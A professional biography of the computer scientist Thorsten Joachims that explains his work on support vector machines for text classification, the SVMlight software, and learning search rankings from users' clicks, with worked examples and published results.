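# Thorsten Joachims: a professional biography

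## Education in Dortmund and Pittsburgh, and the move to Cornell

Thorsten Joachims is a German computer scientist who works on machine learning and on information retrieval, the study of finding things in large collections of documents. He has taught at Cornell University in Ithaca, New York, since 2001, and in 2026 he became its vice provost for artificial intelligence strategy. The bibliography page *Thorsten Joachims* lists at least 223 of his papers from 1997 to 2025. He is known mostly for two bodies of work. As a doctoral student, he applied the support vector machine (SVM), then a new learning method, to text classification, the automatic sorting of documents into categories, and wrote the SVMlight software to train SVMs. At Cornell, he studied what a search engine can learn from the results its users click and how those clicks can be misleading. Search engines and recommendation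 services now routinely learn from their users' behavior, a problem Joachims has worked on since the web's first years.

Joachims grew up in Germany and took a computer science program at high school, which was very unusual at the time, as he recalled in SIGKDD Explorations' *An Interview with Dr. Thorsten Joachims* (2020). He also took part in the Bundeswettbewerb Informatik, a national computing contest for young people. Many of its problems were puzzles that a program solves by search and backtracking, trying a series of moves and returning to an earlier choice when the series fails. He liked the problems about intelligent behavior best, and was fascinated that the computer could seem better at a puzzle than the person who had programmed it. He already knew that he wanted to work in artificial intelligence.

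He began studying computer science at the University of Dortmund. In 1994 he went to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh as a visiting scholar with Tom Mitchell, one of the founders of modern machine learning. He had planned to stay nine months but remained until 1996. His stay lasted one and a half years according to VideoLectures' short biography, *Thorsten Joachims*, but he said in the interview that it lasted two.

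### WebWatcher

When the web was new, finding anything on it was hard. Catalogs such as Lycos indexed pages by their words. Freitag, Joachims and Mitchell (1995) objected in *WebWatcher* that such tools ignored the links between pages and the order in which people followed them. The program they built with Robert Armstrong, also called WebWatcher, used those paths.

A user who wanted help clicked a link to WebWatcher and filled in a form, giving, for example, the author or title of a technical paper. The program sent back a copy of the page the user had come from, with a banner at the top and a pair of eyes around any link it recommended. Every link on the copy led through WebWatcher, so when the user clicked one, the program fetched the new page, altered it in the same way and recorded the click in a log. Users could ignore the advice at any step, and they ended a session by clicking either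 "I found it" or "I give up".

Ideally such a program would estimate how likely each link is to lie on a shortest path to what the user wants. In *WebWatcher*, Armstrong, Freitag and colleagues (1995) settled for a simpler quantity, the probability that a user with a given goal, on a given page, will choose a given link, because data on the links people followed were easier to get. Each click supplied a training example for every link on the page, labeled as chosen or not chosen. The program described a link by about 530 yes-or-no features, each recording whether a particular word occurred. There were 200 features for the text of the link, 200 for the sentence around it and 100 for the headings above it. The remaining 30 or so recorded whether words from the user's stated goal appeared in any of those places.

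For the test, three people carried out 30 searches for technical papers, all starting from the same page about machine learning. The researchers compared several learning methods by training each on 29 searches and testing it on the remaining one, repeating this until every search had served once as the test. Winnow, an algorithm that learns by multiplying the weights of words up or down, had the link the user took as its first choice in 30% of cases and among its top three in 54%. Pages had 16 links on average, and a random choice was right 6% of the time. In the 10% of cases where Winnow was most confident, its first choice matched the user's 53% of the time.

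That is a clear gain over chance, but the sample was small, and Armstrong and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether the result would hold for other users, goals or parts of the web. The test also measured whether the program's predictions matched people's clicks. Seven of the 30 searches failed, so some of the clicks the program learned to predict did not lead to a paper.

WebWatcher went into real use. In *Web Watcher*, Joachims, Freitag and Mitchell (1997) compared it to a museum guide and reported that it had given more than 5,000 tours of the web pages of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science. It was an early attempt to learn from implicit feedback, which is evidence of people's preferences taken from their behavior rather than from ratings they were asked to give.

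### Katharina Morik's group

Joachims returned to Dortmund and continued to work on the subject, writing *Einsatz eines intelligenten, lernenden Agenten für das World Wide Web* (1996), on the use of a learning agent for the web. This was probably the thesis for his Diplom, which he received in 1997. The Diplom was the German degree that then preceded a doctorate. In April 1997 Katharina Morik, who held the university's chair in artificial intelligence, began teaching a seminar on the same kind of program (Universität Dortmund, *Seminar "Lernende Agenten im WWW"*). She became his doctoral supervisor.

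Morik had come to machine learning from work on language and logic. According to TU Dortmund, she received her doctorate at Hamburg in 1981, worked there on a system that conducted dialogues in German, and then led a project in Berlin that built the first German system to combine machine learning with the collection of expert knowledge. She moved to Dortmund in 1991. Much of her group's work in the 1990s concerned inductive logic programming, in which a program uses examples and background facts to learn rules written in formal logic. The group applied such methods to relational databases, medicine and mobile robots, which had to form concepts such as "doorway" from sensor readings.

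Joachims's own research was statistical rather than logic-based. In November 1997 the group published his research report *Text Categorization with Support Vector Machines* (Joachims, 1997), which began the work he became known for.

### Text classification and the support vector machine

Text classification starts from documents that people have already labeled, such as news stories marked as about wheat or corporate takeovers. A learning program derives a rule from these examples and applies it to new documents. A document may belong to several categories or to none, so Joachims treated each category as a separate yes-or-no question.

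The program works on numbers, which usually come from counting words and ignoring their order. In Joachims's example, someone writes to a computer graphics newsgroup looking for the specifications of Apple's QuickTime. The message becomes a list with a 3 for "specs", a 2 for "quicktime", a 1 each for "unix" and "references", and a 0 for "baseball", "hockey" and nearly everything else. Before counting, the program reduces words to their stems, so that "computes", "computing" and "computer" all count as "comput". It also drops very common words such as "and", along with words that occur fewer than three times in the training documents. It then multiplies each count by log(*n*/DF), where *n* is the number of training documents and DF is the number that contain the word. A word found in every document gets a weight of log 1, or zero, and a rare word gets a high weight. Finally, the program scales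 each list to the same length so that long documents do not outweigh short ones.

Each document is now a point in a space with one dimension per word, often 10,000 dimensions or more. The SVM looks for a flat boundary in this space that separates the documents in a category from all others. Vladimir Vapnik developed the method with colleagues including Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Corinna Cortes.

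Suppose the task is to recognize messages about computing using only the raw counts of two words, "specs" and "baseball". Two computing messages have the counts (3, 1) and (4, 0), and two sports messages have (1, 3) and (0, 5). Many straight lines separate the two pairs, but some pass so close to one of the points that a new message only slightly different from it could fall on the wrong side. The SVM uses the line that is as far as possible from the nearest points on both sides. Here that is the diagonal where the two counts are equal. The nearest points are (3, 1) and (1, 3), and their distance from the line, about 1.41 units, is the margin. These two points are called the support vectors. They alone determine the line, so moving (0, 5) to (0, 9) would not change it.

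Real documents seldom separate so cleanly, because some are odd and some carry the wrong label. The soft-margin version of the SVM allows for exceptions at a price. Joachims (2001), in *A Statistical Learning Model of Text Classification for Support Vector Machines*, states it as an optimization problem:

minimize ½ (**w** · **w**) + *C* (ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξₙ)

subject to *y*ᵢ (**w** · **x**ᵢ + *b*) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0, for every *i* from 1 to *n*

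Here *n* is again the number of training documents, and **x**ᵢ is the list of word counts for document *i*. The label *y*ᵢ is +1 if the document belongs to the category and −1 otherwise. The list **w** holds one weight per word. The product **w** · **x**ᵢ is the sum of each count times its word's weight, and **w** · **w** is the sum of the squared weights. The number *b* shifts the boundary away from the origin. A new document with counts **x** goes into the category if **w** · **x** + *b* is positive. The slack ξᵢ (the Greek letter xi) measures how far document *i* falls on the wrong side of its edge of the margin, and *C* is a positive number, chosen in advance, that sets how heavily slack is penalized.

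In the example, the solution is a weight of ½ for "specs", −½ for "baseball", and *b* = 0. The message (3, 1) scores 1 and (1, 3) scores −1, so neither needs any slack. The margin equals 1 divided by the square root of **w** · **w**, so smaller weights give a wider gap. Suppose we add a computing message with the counts (1, 2). If the line stays where it is, this message scores −½ and needs a slack of 1½; any slack above 1 means that a document lies on the wrong side. A large *C* favors reducing such errors over keeping the margin wide, and a small *C* does the opposite.

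A learning method with too much freedom fits chance patterns in its training examples and does badly on new ones. With ordinary linear rules, that freedom grows with the number of features. Vapnik showed that for boundaries with a wide margin, the limit on this freedom need not depend on the number of features. This makes such boundaries attractive for text, because having ten thousand words as features is not an obstacle in itself.

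### Intensive care

Joachims and Morik combined their two approaches in a study of intensive care. Morik, Brockhausen and Joachims (1999), in *Combining statistical learning with a knowledge-based approach*, used records of 147 patients from a 16-bed intensive care unit in Dortmund, with 118 attributes and measurements taken every minute. They wanted a system that would recommend changes in the doses of six drugs acting on the heart and circulation. An SVM trained with SVMlight would propose a change, and logical rules about the drugs' effects would check it.

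They first used only moments when a doctor had changed a dose, and had the SVM predict whether the dose had gone up or down. It was right in 81% to 87% of test cases, depending on the drug. On 40 cases involving dobutamine, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat, the SVM matched the recorded decision 34 times, and a doctor who saw the same data matched it 32 times, but 40 cases are too few to rank the two. Including up to an hour of the patient's history did not significantly improve on using only the measurements from one minute before. This agreed with doctors' own accounts that they mostly go by what they find on entering the room.

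Deciding whether to change a dose at all was harder. Over 473 test cases, the SVM's output matched the doctor's choice to raise, lower or keep the dose 63% of the time for dobutamine and 79% of the time for adrenaline. It was the opposite change in only about 1.5% of cases.

Agreement with the doctor is a doubtful standard, however, since different doctors reach the same result with different drugs. The researchers therefore used Morik's logic to compare the effects of the SVM's proposal with those of the doctor's actual decision. Michael Imhoff, who led the intensive care unit, supplied the medical knowledge for the 39 rules and 88 facts from which the system derived these effects. For dobutamine, the derived effects were the same in 81% of cases, while the decisions themselves were the same in 63%. The 81% figure depends on the accuracy of the rules. When the researchers compared the rules'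 predictions with the patients' records, 18% of the predicted effects were the opposite of what had happened. Another 59% counted as agreement because the patient's state had stayed stable, and only 23% matched an observed change in the predicted direction.

Morik and Joachims published further work on intensive care with Imhoff and others in 2000 and 2002. They and Stefan Wrobel also wrote the chapter on machine learning and data mining for a German textbook of artificial intelligence published in 2000.

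### The GMD and Cornell

In 2000 Joachims moved to the GMD, a German research center for information technology in Sankt Augustin, where Morik had worked before she came to Dortmund. He spent about a year in the knowledge discovery team of its Institute for Autonomous Intelligent Systems. VideoLectures calls this a postdoctoral post, but ScholarLink's *Dr. Thorsten Joachims* dates his Dortmund doctorate to 2001, so he may have started before he formally received the degree. His dissertation was on text classification with SVMs.

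Joachims interviewed at Cornell in 2001. The computer science department customarily gathers its whole faculty for lunch and coffee with each candidate. He told SIGKDD Explorations that over coffee he had talked about the privacy problems he expected from the click data that search engines were just starting to collect. He joined the faculty that year.

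## SVMlight and the classification of text

In 1998 Joachims published his research report on text as a conference paper, *Text Categorization with Support Vector Machines: Learning with Many Relevant Features*. At the time, people training text classifiers usually first discarded most of the words, because the common learning methods worked poorly with ten thousand features. Joachims argued that the discarded words contained useful evidence.

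To show this, he ranked the words in a set of Reuters news stories by how much information each gave about whether a story concerned a corporate acquisition. He then trained a simple classifier on one band of the ranking at a time. He measured its precision, the share of the stories it accepts that belong to the category, and its recall, the share of the category's stories that it finds. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall, so he used the value at which the two are equal, called the breakeven point, as the score. In the figures Joachims published in 2001, the classifier scored 89.6 with the 200 best words. With only the words ranked below 4,000, it still scored 47.5, against 21.8 for random guessing. Those low-ranked words are unlikely to all carry the same information, so a good classifier should combine many of them. However, the experiment covered only one category.

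Joachims also argued that SVMs suit text because each document uses only a few of the thousands of possible words. Jyrki Kivinen, Manfred Warmuth and Peter Auer had found that methods that learn by adding to their weights do well when many features matter but each example has only a few of them. SVMs resemble these methods, whereas the Winnow algorithm in WebWatcher multiplies its weights.

He also observed that a flat boundary could separate every category in his medical test collection without error. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the collection had more features (15,561) than training documents (10,000), and in that case a flat boundary can usually separate even randomly assigned labels. The width of the margin is more informative, but Joachims reported measurements of it only later.

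### The tests on Reuters and Ohsumed

The first collection, Reuters-21578, consists of newswire stories from 1987. Joachims used 9,603 for training and 3,299 for testing, with 90 categories and 9,962 distinct words. The second came from Ohsumed, a set of medical abstracts, with 10,000 documents for training, 10,000 for testing and 23 disease categories. A Reuters story containing "wheat" very probably belongs in the wheat category, but few of the disease categories in Ohsumed can be identified so directly from words.

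Joachims compared the SVMs with four established methods. Naive Bayes estimates how probable each word is inside and outside a category and treats the words as independent. The Rocchio algorithm averages the category's documents and subtracts a multiple of the average of all the others. The *k*-nearest-neighbor method classifies a document by the categories of the most similar training documents, and C4.5 builds a tree of yes-or-no questions. The SVMs used polynomial and radial basis function (RBF) kernels, functions that replace the product of two documents' word counts with another measure of similarity so that the boundary can curve. A polynomial kernel of degree 2, for instance, in effect adds pairs of words as features. An RBF kernel measures similarity by distance.

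The breakeven points, pooled over all the categories of each collection, were as follows.

| Method | Reuters | Ohsumed |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 72.0 | 57.0 |
| Rocchio | 79.9 | 56.6 |
| C4.5 | 79.4 | 50.0 |
| *k*-nearest neighbors | 82.3 | 59.1 |
| SVM, polynomial kernel | 86.0 | 65.9 |
| SVM, RBF kernel | 86.4 | 66.0 |

The comparison gave the older methods an advantage, because Joachims reported each of them at the settings that did best on the test documents. He chose the SVMs' kernel settings using only the training documents, and the SVMs used every word. The RBF version beat nearest neighbors on 63 of the 90 Reuters categories, with 19 ties, and on all 23 Ohsumed categories. But C4.5 scored 87.7 on the Reuters category for corn, higher than any of the SVMs.

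Curved boundaries contributed a good part of the gain. Joachims's SVMs with a flat boundary scored 84.2 on Reuters and 60.7 on Ohsumed's medical abstracts, where they beat nearest neighbors by only 1.6 points. These SVMs did not yet use slack. The program dropped training documents that were too hard to separate, which may have lowered the flat version's scores.

Other researchers took up the method quickly. Dumais, Platt and colleagues at Microsoft called his results promising and tested SVMs themselves in *Inductive Learning Algorithms and Representations for Text Categorization* (1998). Zhang and Oles later listed both groups' SVM results among the best reported for text classification, alongside those of a method that combines many decision trees.

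### How SVMlight trains

SVMs were slow to train. In 1998 they took about as long as C4.5 and longer than the other three methods, and large collections were out of reach for standard software. The difficulty lies in the form of the problem that the computer solves. Instead of looking for the word weights directly, most SVM programs look for one number αᵢ (alpha) per training document:

minimize ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ *y*ᵢ *y*ⱼ *k*(**x**ᵢ, **x**ⱼ) − Σᵢ αᵢ

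subject to Σᵢ *y*ᵢ αᵢ = 0 and 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ *C*, for every *i*

Here *k* is the kernel, and the labels *y*ᵢ and the constant *C* are defined as before. For a flat boundary, *k* is the dot product of two lists of word counts, and adding up αᵢ*y*ᵢ**x**ᵢ over all documents gives the weights **w**. Only support vectors have an α above zero. In the earlier example with "specs" and "baseball", the messages (3, 1) and (1, 3) each have an α of ¼ and the other two have an α of 0, which gives the weights ½ and −½.

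The double sum requires a kernel value for every pair of documents. For 10,000 documents, storing these 100 million values at eight bytes each would take about 800 megabytes, but Joachims's workstation had 128 megabytes of memory. Recomputing each value whenever the program needs it would save memory but take far too long.

*Making Large-Scale SVM Learning Practical* (Joachims, 1998) built on a method by Edgar Osuna, Robert Freund and Federico Girosi. The method holds nearly all the α values fixed, solves the problem for the few that remain, called the working set, and repeats with another set. Each round gets closer to the solution, but the speed depends heavily on which values the program picks for the working set.

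SVMlight picks a working set of the αᵢ values that should give the steepest improvement in the objective. It calculates how fast the objective changes with each αᵢ, multiplies this slope by the label *y*ᵢ and sorts the documents by the result. It takes half the working set from the top of the list and half from the bottom, skipping any αᵢ that is at its limit and would have to move past it. It draws from both ends because the sum of *y*ᵢαᵢ must stay at zero, so a change in one value has to balance a change in another.

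In the small example, all four α values start at zero, and the two computing messages tie, as do the two sports messages. If the program picks (3, 1) and (1, 3), their α values must be equal, so the objective reduces to 4α² − 2α, which is smallest at α = ¼. This gives the full solution in one round. If the program had picked (4, 0) and (0, 5), it would have needed more rounds.

After each round, the program updates the scores of all the documents, which requires only the table rows for the working set. It caches recently computed rows and discards the least recently used one when the cache is full. Documents that become support vectors tend to enter the working set many times, so the cache avoids much repeated computation.

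Joachims further reduced the computation with a technique he called shrinking, which exploits the fact that the α of some documents soon settles at 0 or at *C*. If the estimates for a document have pointed to the same limit for 100 rounds in a row, the program fixes the document's α there and stops computing anything for it. This guess can be wrong, so after solving the smaller problem, the program checks the documents it set aside and, if necessary, resumes work on the full problem.

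To decide when to stop training, SVMlight multiplies each document's score by its label. At the solution, this product is at least 1 for documents with an α of 0, at most 1 for those with an α of *C*, and exactly 1 for the rest. Training stops when all these conditions hold to within 0.001. A stricter tolerance made training take considerably longer and did not improve predictions on the tasks Joachims tried.

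Joachims timed SVMlight on four tasks. John Platt of Microsoft had run his new method, sequential minimal optimization (SMO), on two of them. SMO always works on two α values at a time and chooses them by different rules than SVMlight does.

| Task | Training examples | SVMlight | SMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting household income | 32,562 | 64 minutes | 129 minutes |
| Classifying web pages | 49,749 | 47 minutes | 64 minutes |
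| Ohsumed, cardiovascular diseases | 46,160 | 8.5 hours | not run |
| Finding faces in images | 8,200 | 23 minutes | not run |

Platt's computer was faster, so SVMlight's lead would have been larger on equal machines. Chunking, an older method, took more than three hours on 11,221 of the income examples, while SVMlight took seven minutes. All these runs used RBF kernels. For linear boundaries, SMO had a shortcut that SVMlight did not yet have.

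On the smallest Ohsumed task, training with the new method of choosing the working set took less than a third as long as with a simpler rule. Enlarging the cache from 2 to 80 megabytes made training 2.8 times as fast. But training time still grew roughly with the square of the number of examples on the income and Ohsumed tasks.

### Learning from unlabeled documents

Someone has to label the training documents, and there are often few of them. For example, a user who marks a handful of search results as relevant wants the program to sort the rest of one particular collection, which it can read in advance. Vapnik called learning in this situation transduction. In 1999 Joachims applied the idea to text with the transductive SVM, which looks for the test-document labels that allow a boundary to separate the training and test documents together with the widest margin.

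Joachims explained why this should help in a chapter of *Semi-Supervised Learning*. Words on one subject tend to occur together. A Google search for pages with both "pepper" and "salt" returned 3.5 million results, while one for "pepper" and "physics" returned 248,000, although "physics" was more common on the web than "salt". If a training document and a test document about physics share no informative words, a third document that shares words with both can still link them, even if it is unlabeled. A boundary with a wide margin on all the documents tends to run between clusters of documents linked in this way rather than through them.

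Finding the best labels exactly was feasible only for fewer than about 100 test documents. SVMlight finds an approximate answer instead and can handle up to 100,000. It labels the test documents with an ordinary SVM, then repeatedly swaps the labels of one positive and one negative document where this improves the solution. The test documents are given little weight at first and more as the search goes on.

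Joachims tested the transductive SVM on the ten largest Reuters categories. Its lead over the ordinary SVM was largest with the smallest training set, which had 17 documents. The lead shrank as he added labeled documents, and with 9,603 the two performed about equally. With 17 training documents, the lead grew as the number of test documents rose from 206 to 3,299. Olivier Chapelle and colleagues later found that the transductive SVM nearly halved the error on newsgroup messages when they had 16 labeled examples.

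The method assumes that the boundary between categories follows the clusters in the unlabeled data, which is not always true. Mark-A. Krogel and Tobias Scheffer found that it did significantly worse than an ordinary SVM at predicting the functions of proteins. On a set of standard benchmark problems outside text, Joachims found only small differences. Even on text, the widest margin usually comes from putting every test document in the same category, which is useless. SVMlight avoids this by fixing the share of positive documents beforehand, using either a value the user specifies or the share in the training set. A share taken from 17 training documents can easily be wrong. Joachims acknowledged that the need for such a rule pointed to a problem with the approach.

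In 2006 Léon Bottou and colleagues published a faster algorithm for transductive SVMs with curved boundaries, in a paper that Joachims handled as the journal's editor.

### The dissertation and the book

Joachims's dissertation, *The Maximum-Margin Approach to Learning Text Classifiers*, combined methods and algorithms with a theory of why SVMs worked on text and when they would fail, which good benchmark scores had not explained. Kluwer published the dissertation in 2002 as *Learning to Classify Text Using Support Vector Machines*. The German Informatics Society included his summary, *The maximum-margin approach to learning text classifiers* (2003), in its volume of outstanding dissertations.

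The theory starts from the margin, which matters more for an SVM than the number of features. Dividing the squared length of the longest document's word-count vector by the squared margin gives a rough "effective" number of features. For the ten largest Reuters categories, Joachims found values between 378 and 2,082, in a space of 27,658 words. These values added a margin-based measure to the 1998 observation that the categories were separable. The Ohsumed categories were harder, with values up to 11,614.

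He then traced the margin back to the words. Four Reuters stories about acquisitions may have no content words in common, yet each contains several words typical of the subject. His model therefore sorts the vocabulary into groups, such as common words that suggest the category or rare words that count against it. Group *i* has *f*ᵢ words. A document in the category contains *p*ᵢ occurrences of them, and a document outside it contains *q*ᵢ. For an SVM whose boundary passes through the origin, trained on *n* documents, the expected error is then at most

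*R*² / (*n* + 1) × (*a* + 2*b* + *c*) / (*ac* − *b*²)

where *a* is the sum of *p*ᵢ²/*f*ᵢ over all groups, *b* the sum of *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ/*f*ᵢ and *c* the sum of *q*ᵢ²/*f*ᵢ. *R* is the greatest length of a document's list of counts. It stays fairly small because most words in a document occur only once or twice. The limit on the error falls when the groups differ more between the two kinds of document, and when each document contains more of the telltale words.

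One test was to recognize course pages among web pages from university computer science departments. A group of 98 common words, including "exam" and "syllabus", occurred 77 times in an average course page and 29 times in other pages of the same length. With all seven groups of words, the formula gives an error limit of about 443/(*n* + 1), or 11.2% for 3,957 training pages. The measured error was 4.4%. For Reuters stories about company earnings, the limit was 1.5% and the measured error 1.3%. For the Ohsumed category of pathology, the limit was 94.5%, too high to be of much use, and the measured error was 23.1%.

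The model ranked the three tasks correctly by difficulty, but a random ordering would do so one time in six. It also assumes that all documents are the same length. Because it gives only an upper bound on the error, it cannot be used to identify tasks on which an SVM must fail.

The dissertation also offered a cheap way to estimate the error of a trained SVM. The usual careful method is leave-one-out testing, which the WebWatcher researchers had used on their 30 searches. For 10,000 documents it means training 10,000 times, each time without the one document that serves as the test. Joachims (1999), in *Estimating the Generalization Performance of a SVM Efficiently*, proved that a document can cause an error in this test only if

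2αᵢ*R*² + ξᵢ ≥ 1

where ξᵢ is the document's slack and *R*² is now a limit on how far a document's product with itself can exceed its product with another document. The program already has αᵢ and ξᵢ after training once, so it only has to count the documents that meet the condition. Similar counts give estimates of precision and recall, which matter more than the error rate when a category is rare.

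The estimate tends to be too high. In the example with four messages, *R*² is 25, so both support vectors meet the condition and the estimated error is 50%. Yet if we remove any one of the four messages and train again, the SVM still classifies the removed message correctly. For text, Joachims recommended replacing the 2 with a 1, which makes the estimate less pessimistic. *Stopping Conditions for Exact Computation of Leave-One-Out Error in Support Vector Machines* argues that bounds of this kind are efficient but imprecise, and that an accurate figure still requires computing the leave-one-out error exactly.

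### SVMstruct and linear-time training

Joachims continued to develop SVMlight at Cornell. In August 2002, just after the book came out, he released version 5.00, which could also learn to rank search results (Joachims's announcement *SVM-light*). In 2004 he announced extensions for problems whose answers are more complicated than yes or no (Joachims, *SVM-Light Versions for Learning Grammars, Sequence Alignments, and Multi-class Rules*). He had developed the underlying method, SVMstruct, with Ioannis Tsochantaridis, Thomas Hofmann and Yasemin Altun.

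One such problem is parsing, where the input is a sentence and the answer is a tree showing its grammatical structure. SVMstruct learns weights that give every possible tree a score, and the correct tree must outscore each wrong one by a margin. A long sentence can have more possible trees than a computer could list, and each wrong tree adds a condition to the optimization problem. The program therefore starts with no conditions. It searches for the wrong tree that violates the margin most, adds the condition for that tree, solves the problem again and repeats until no violation exceeds a set tolerance. A limited number of conditions is enough, provided the program can efficiently find the worst violation. Thomas Finley, a doctoral student at Cornell, later worked with Joachims on using the method to group items into clusters, and on problems where an exact search is too slow.

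In 2006 Joachims applied the same approach to ordinary SVMs with flat boundaries. He replaced the standard formulation's separate slack for each document with a single slack for the whole training set and a condition for every possible subset of the documents. This creates far more conditions, but the most violated one is easy to find because it corresponds to the subset of documents that currently score below 1 on their own side. In each round, the program adds that condition and solves a small problem. The maximum number of rounds does not depend on the number of documents, so training time grows only in proportion to the size of the collection. This removed the roughly quadratic growth he had measured in 1998, though only for flat boundaries. With Finley and Chun-Nam Yu, he then used the single slack to speed up SVMstruct as well.

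### Later use

SVMlight gained many users beyond Dortmund and Cornell. According to TU Dortmund's online feature list, it can handle several hundred thousand training examples. Cauchois's *Interface to Thorsten Joachims' SVM-Light* made it available to Python programmers. Other software gradually replaced it. LIBSVM, by Chih-Chung Chang and Chih-Jen Lin in Taiwan, also solves for a small working set at a time and became the more common choice for nonlinear classifiers. LIBLINEAR and methods that update the weights after every few examples proved very fast for linear ones.

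Neural networks pretrained on large amounts of text have since overtaken SVMs on most text classification benchmarks. They learn from word order, which the word counts used in 1998 did not capture, and can often work with few or no labeled examples. SVMs remain useful where data or computing power is limited, and as a baseline for newer methods. The Python library scikit-learn provides them through LIBSVM and LIBLINEAR. It still reads files in SVMlight's format, in which each line holds a label followed by the index and value of each nonzero feature.

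## Learning from clicks with students and collaborators at Cornell

At Cornell, Joachims returned to learning from clicks, which he had first worked on with WebWatcher. In October 2001 he ran his own web searches through Striver, a search engine he had built, which logged the results it showed him and the ones he clicked. Large search engines could collect such clickthrough data in almost unlimited amounts at very little cost, whereas the usual training data for ranking came from experts who judged documents one by one. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, Joachims (2002) used clickthrough data for learning to rank, which means training a system to put a list of items in the best order for a user.

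Joachims had evidence against treating a click as a vote for the page. It came from LASER, a search engine for Carnegie Mellon's computer science pages that he had worked on with Justin Boyan and Dayne Freitag in 1996. LASER could rank pages in three ways, which people judged to be substantially different in quality, but the average position of the clicks was nearly the same for all three (6.26, 6.18 and 6.04). Users apparently clicked the most promising of the results they looked at, even when better pages were further down.

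### Three clicks, five preferences

In the paper's example, a user searches for "support vector machine", gets ten results and clicks numbers 1, 3 and 7. If the user reads from the top, they saw result 2 before clicking result 3 and decided against it. Joachims therefore assumed that a user prefers a clicked result to every unclicked result above it. The three clicks give five preferences:

- 3 over 2
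- 7 over 2
- 7 over 4
- 7 over 5
- 7 over 6

The click on result 1 adds no comparisons, because no result is above it. The rule does not compare the clicked results with one another or use results 8 to 10, which the user may never have seen.

Standard learning methods could not use such pairs directly, so Joachims developed Ranking SVM. It describes the match between a query *q* and a document *d* by a list of features, Φ(*q*, *d*), such as the number of words they share. It then learns a weight for each feature:

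minimize ½ (**w** · **w**) + *C* Σ ξ

subject to **w** · Φ(*q*, *d*ᵢ) ≥ **w** · Φ(*q*, *d*ⱼ) + 1 − ξ and ξ ≥ 0, for every preference of *d*ᵢ over *d*ⱼ

The preferred document must score at least 1 − ξ points more than the other, where each preference has its own slack ξ. Moving both scores to the same side gives **w** · (Φ(*q*, *d*ᵢ) − Φ(*q*, *d*ⱼ)) ≥ 1 − ξ. This is an ordinary SVM problem in which each training example is the difference between two documents' feature vectors, so Joachims could adapt SVMlight to solve it.

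Suppose each document has two features, with values (3, 0) for the preferred document and (1, 1) for the other. The difference is (2, −1). The smallest weights that satisfy this one preference without slack are 0.4 and −0.2, which give the documents scores of 1.2 and 0.2. For a new query, the program scores every candidate and sorts them by score.

Joachims used Kendall's τ (tau) to measure how well two rankings agree. It equals (*P* − *Q*) / (*P* + *Q*), where *P* is the number of document pairs that both rankings put in the same order and *Q* is the number they put in opposite orders. The rankings 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 3, 2, 1, 4, 5 disagree on three of ten pairs, so τ is 0.4. Finding the weights that violate the fewest preferences, and so give the highest τ, is computationally intractable in general. Ranking SVM instead minimizes the total slack, which is never smaller than the number of violated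 preferences.

### Striver and Google

Striver, which had no index of its own, sent each query to Google, MSNSearch, Excite, AltaVista and Hotbot, pooled their top results and showed the 50 it ranked highest. Its ranking used 38 features for where the five engines had placed a page, three for how well the query matched the page's title and address, and about 20,000 for the address, including its length, domain and country.

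Joachims first trained and tested Ranking SVM on his own queries, using the 112 that had led to a click. As he added training queries, its error rate on held-out preferences fell to about 10%, far below the rates for Google and MSNSearch. But this showed only that the method could predict one person's clicks.

On October 31, 2001, he opened Striver to about 20 researchers and students in Katharina Morik's group in Dortmund. By November 20 they had clicked on results for 260 queries, and he trained a new ranking on this data. Until December 2, Striver compared this ranking with one of three others, picked at random for each query. It merged the two rankings into one list so that, however far down users read, they had seen almost the same number of top results from each. Users could not tell which ranking a result came from, so more clicks on one ranking's results indicated that they preferred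 it.

| Learned ranking compared with | Queries with more clicks on the learned ranking | Queries with fewer | Ties | No clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 29 | 13 | 27 | 19 |
| MSNSearch | 18 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Toprank | 21 | 9 | 11 | 11 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Striver used Google's results, so it had not beaten Google as an independent search engine. The comparison with Toprank is more informative because Toprank drew on the same five engines, listing every page that any of them had ranked first, then every page ranked second, and so on. The learned ranking also beat Toprank, so the gain did not come only from pooling the engines.

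The weights suited the people who had supplied the clicks. They raised the ranking of pages from CiteSeer, an index of scientific papers, and of pages with German addresses. A ranking tuned to 20 computer scientists might serve other people badly, which Joachims saw as a reason to tailor search engines to small groups or even individuals.

### Tracking users' eyes

The rule for extracting preferences depended on users reading down the list. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) checked whether they did by recording where people looked. Laura Granka was then at Stanford, and the other co-authors, Bing Pan, Helene Hembrooke and Geri Gay, worked in information science at Cornell.

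They asked 34 Cornell undergraduates to answer ten questions using Google. Five questions called for a particular page, such as the homepage of the statistician Michael Jordan, and five for a fact, such as the location of New York's tallest mountain. The eye tracker gave complete data for 29 students. A second phase gave usable data for 16 other students. Six of them saw Google's normal results, five saw the top two results swapped and five saw the whole list reversed. None of them suspected manipulation. Separate judges then ranked the results by how promising their summaries looked, without seeing Google's order. For the first phase's results, when two judges both had a preference, they agreed 89.5% of the time.

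The students tended to read from the top. Before clicking the third result, they had looked at the second in 82.6% of cases and the first in 73.9%. They looked much less at results below about the sixth, where they usually had to scroll.

The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. To check whether this was because Google had put the better result first, the researchers compared the clicks with the judges' ratings. When students clicked only one of the two, they chose the first in 19 of the 20 cases where the judges rated it higher, and in 5 of the 7 where the judges rated the second higher. When the researchers swapped the top two results, students chose the one shown first in 10 of the 17 cases where the judges rated the other higher. Joachims and colleagues concluded that users trust the search engine's order. This trust contributes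 to position bias, the tendency to see and click results near the top of a list whatever their quality.

Clicks also depended on the quality of the other results in the list. Among clicks on the top five positions, the results students chose had an average rank of 3.27 from the judges in the reversed lists, compared with 2.67 in the other lists. A click therefore does not show that a page is good, since the same page might get no clicks when listed with better ones.

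Comparisons were more reliable. In the first phase, the preferences from the 2002 rule matched the judges' in 80.8% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. With the reversed lists, the figure was 83.0%. When judges rated the full pages instead of just the summaries, it was 78.2%, compared with 86.4% agreement between judges. The rule accounts for users' trust because it records a preference only when they pass over a higher result, and it compares only results from the same list.

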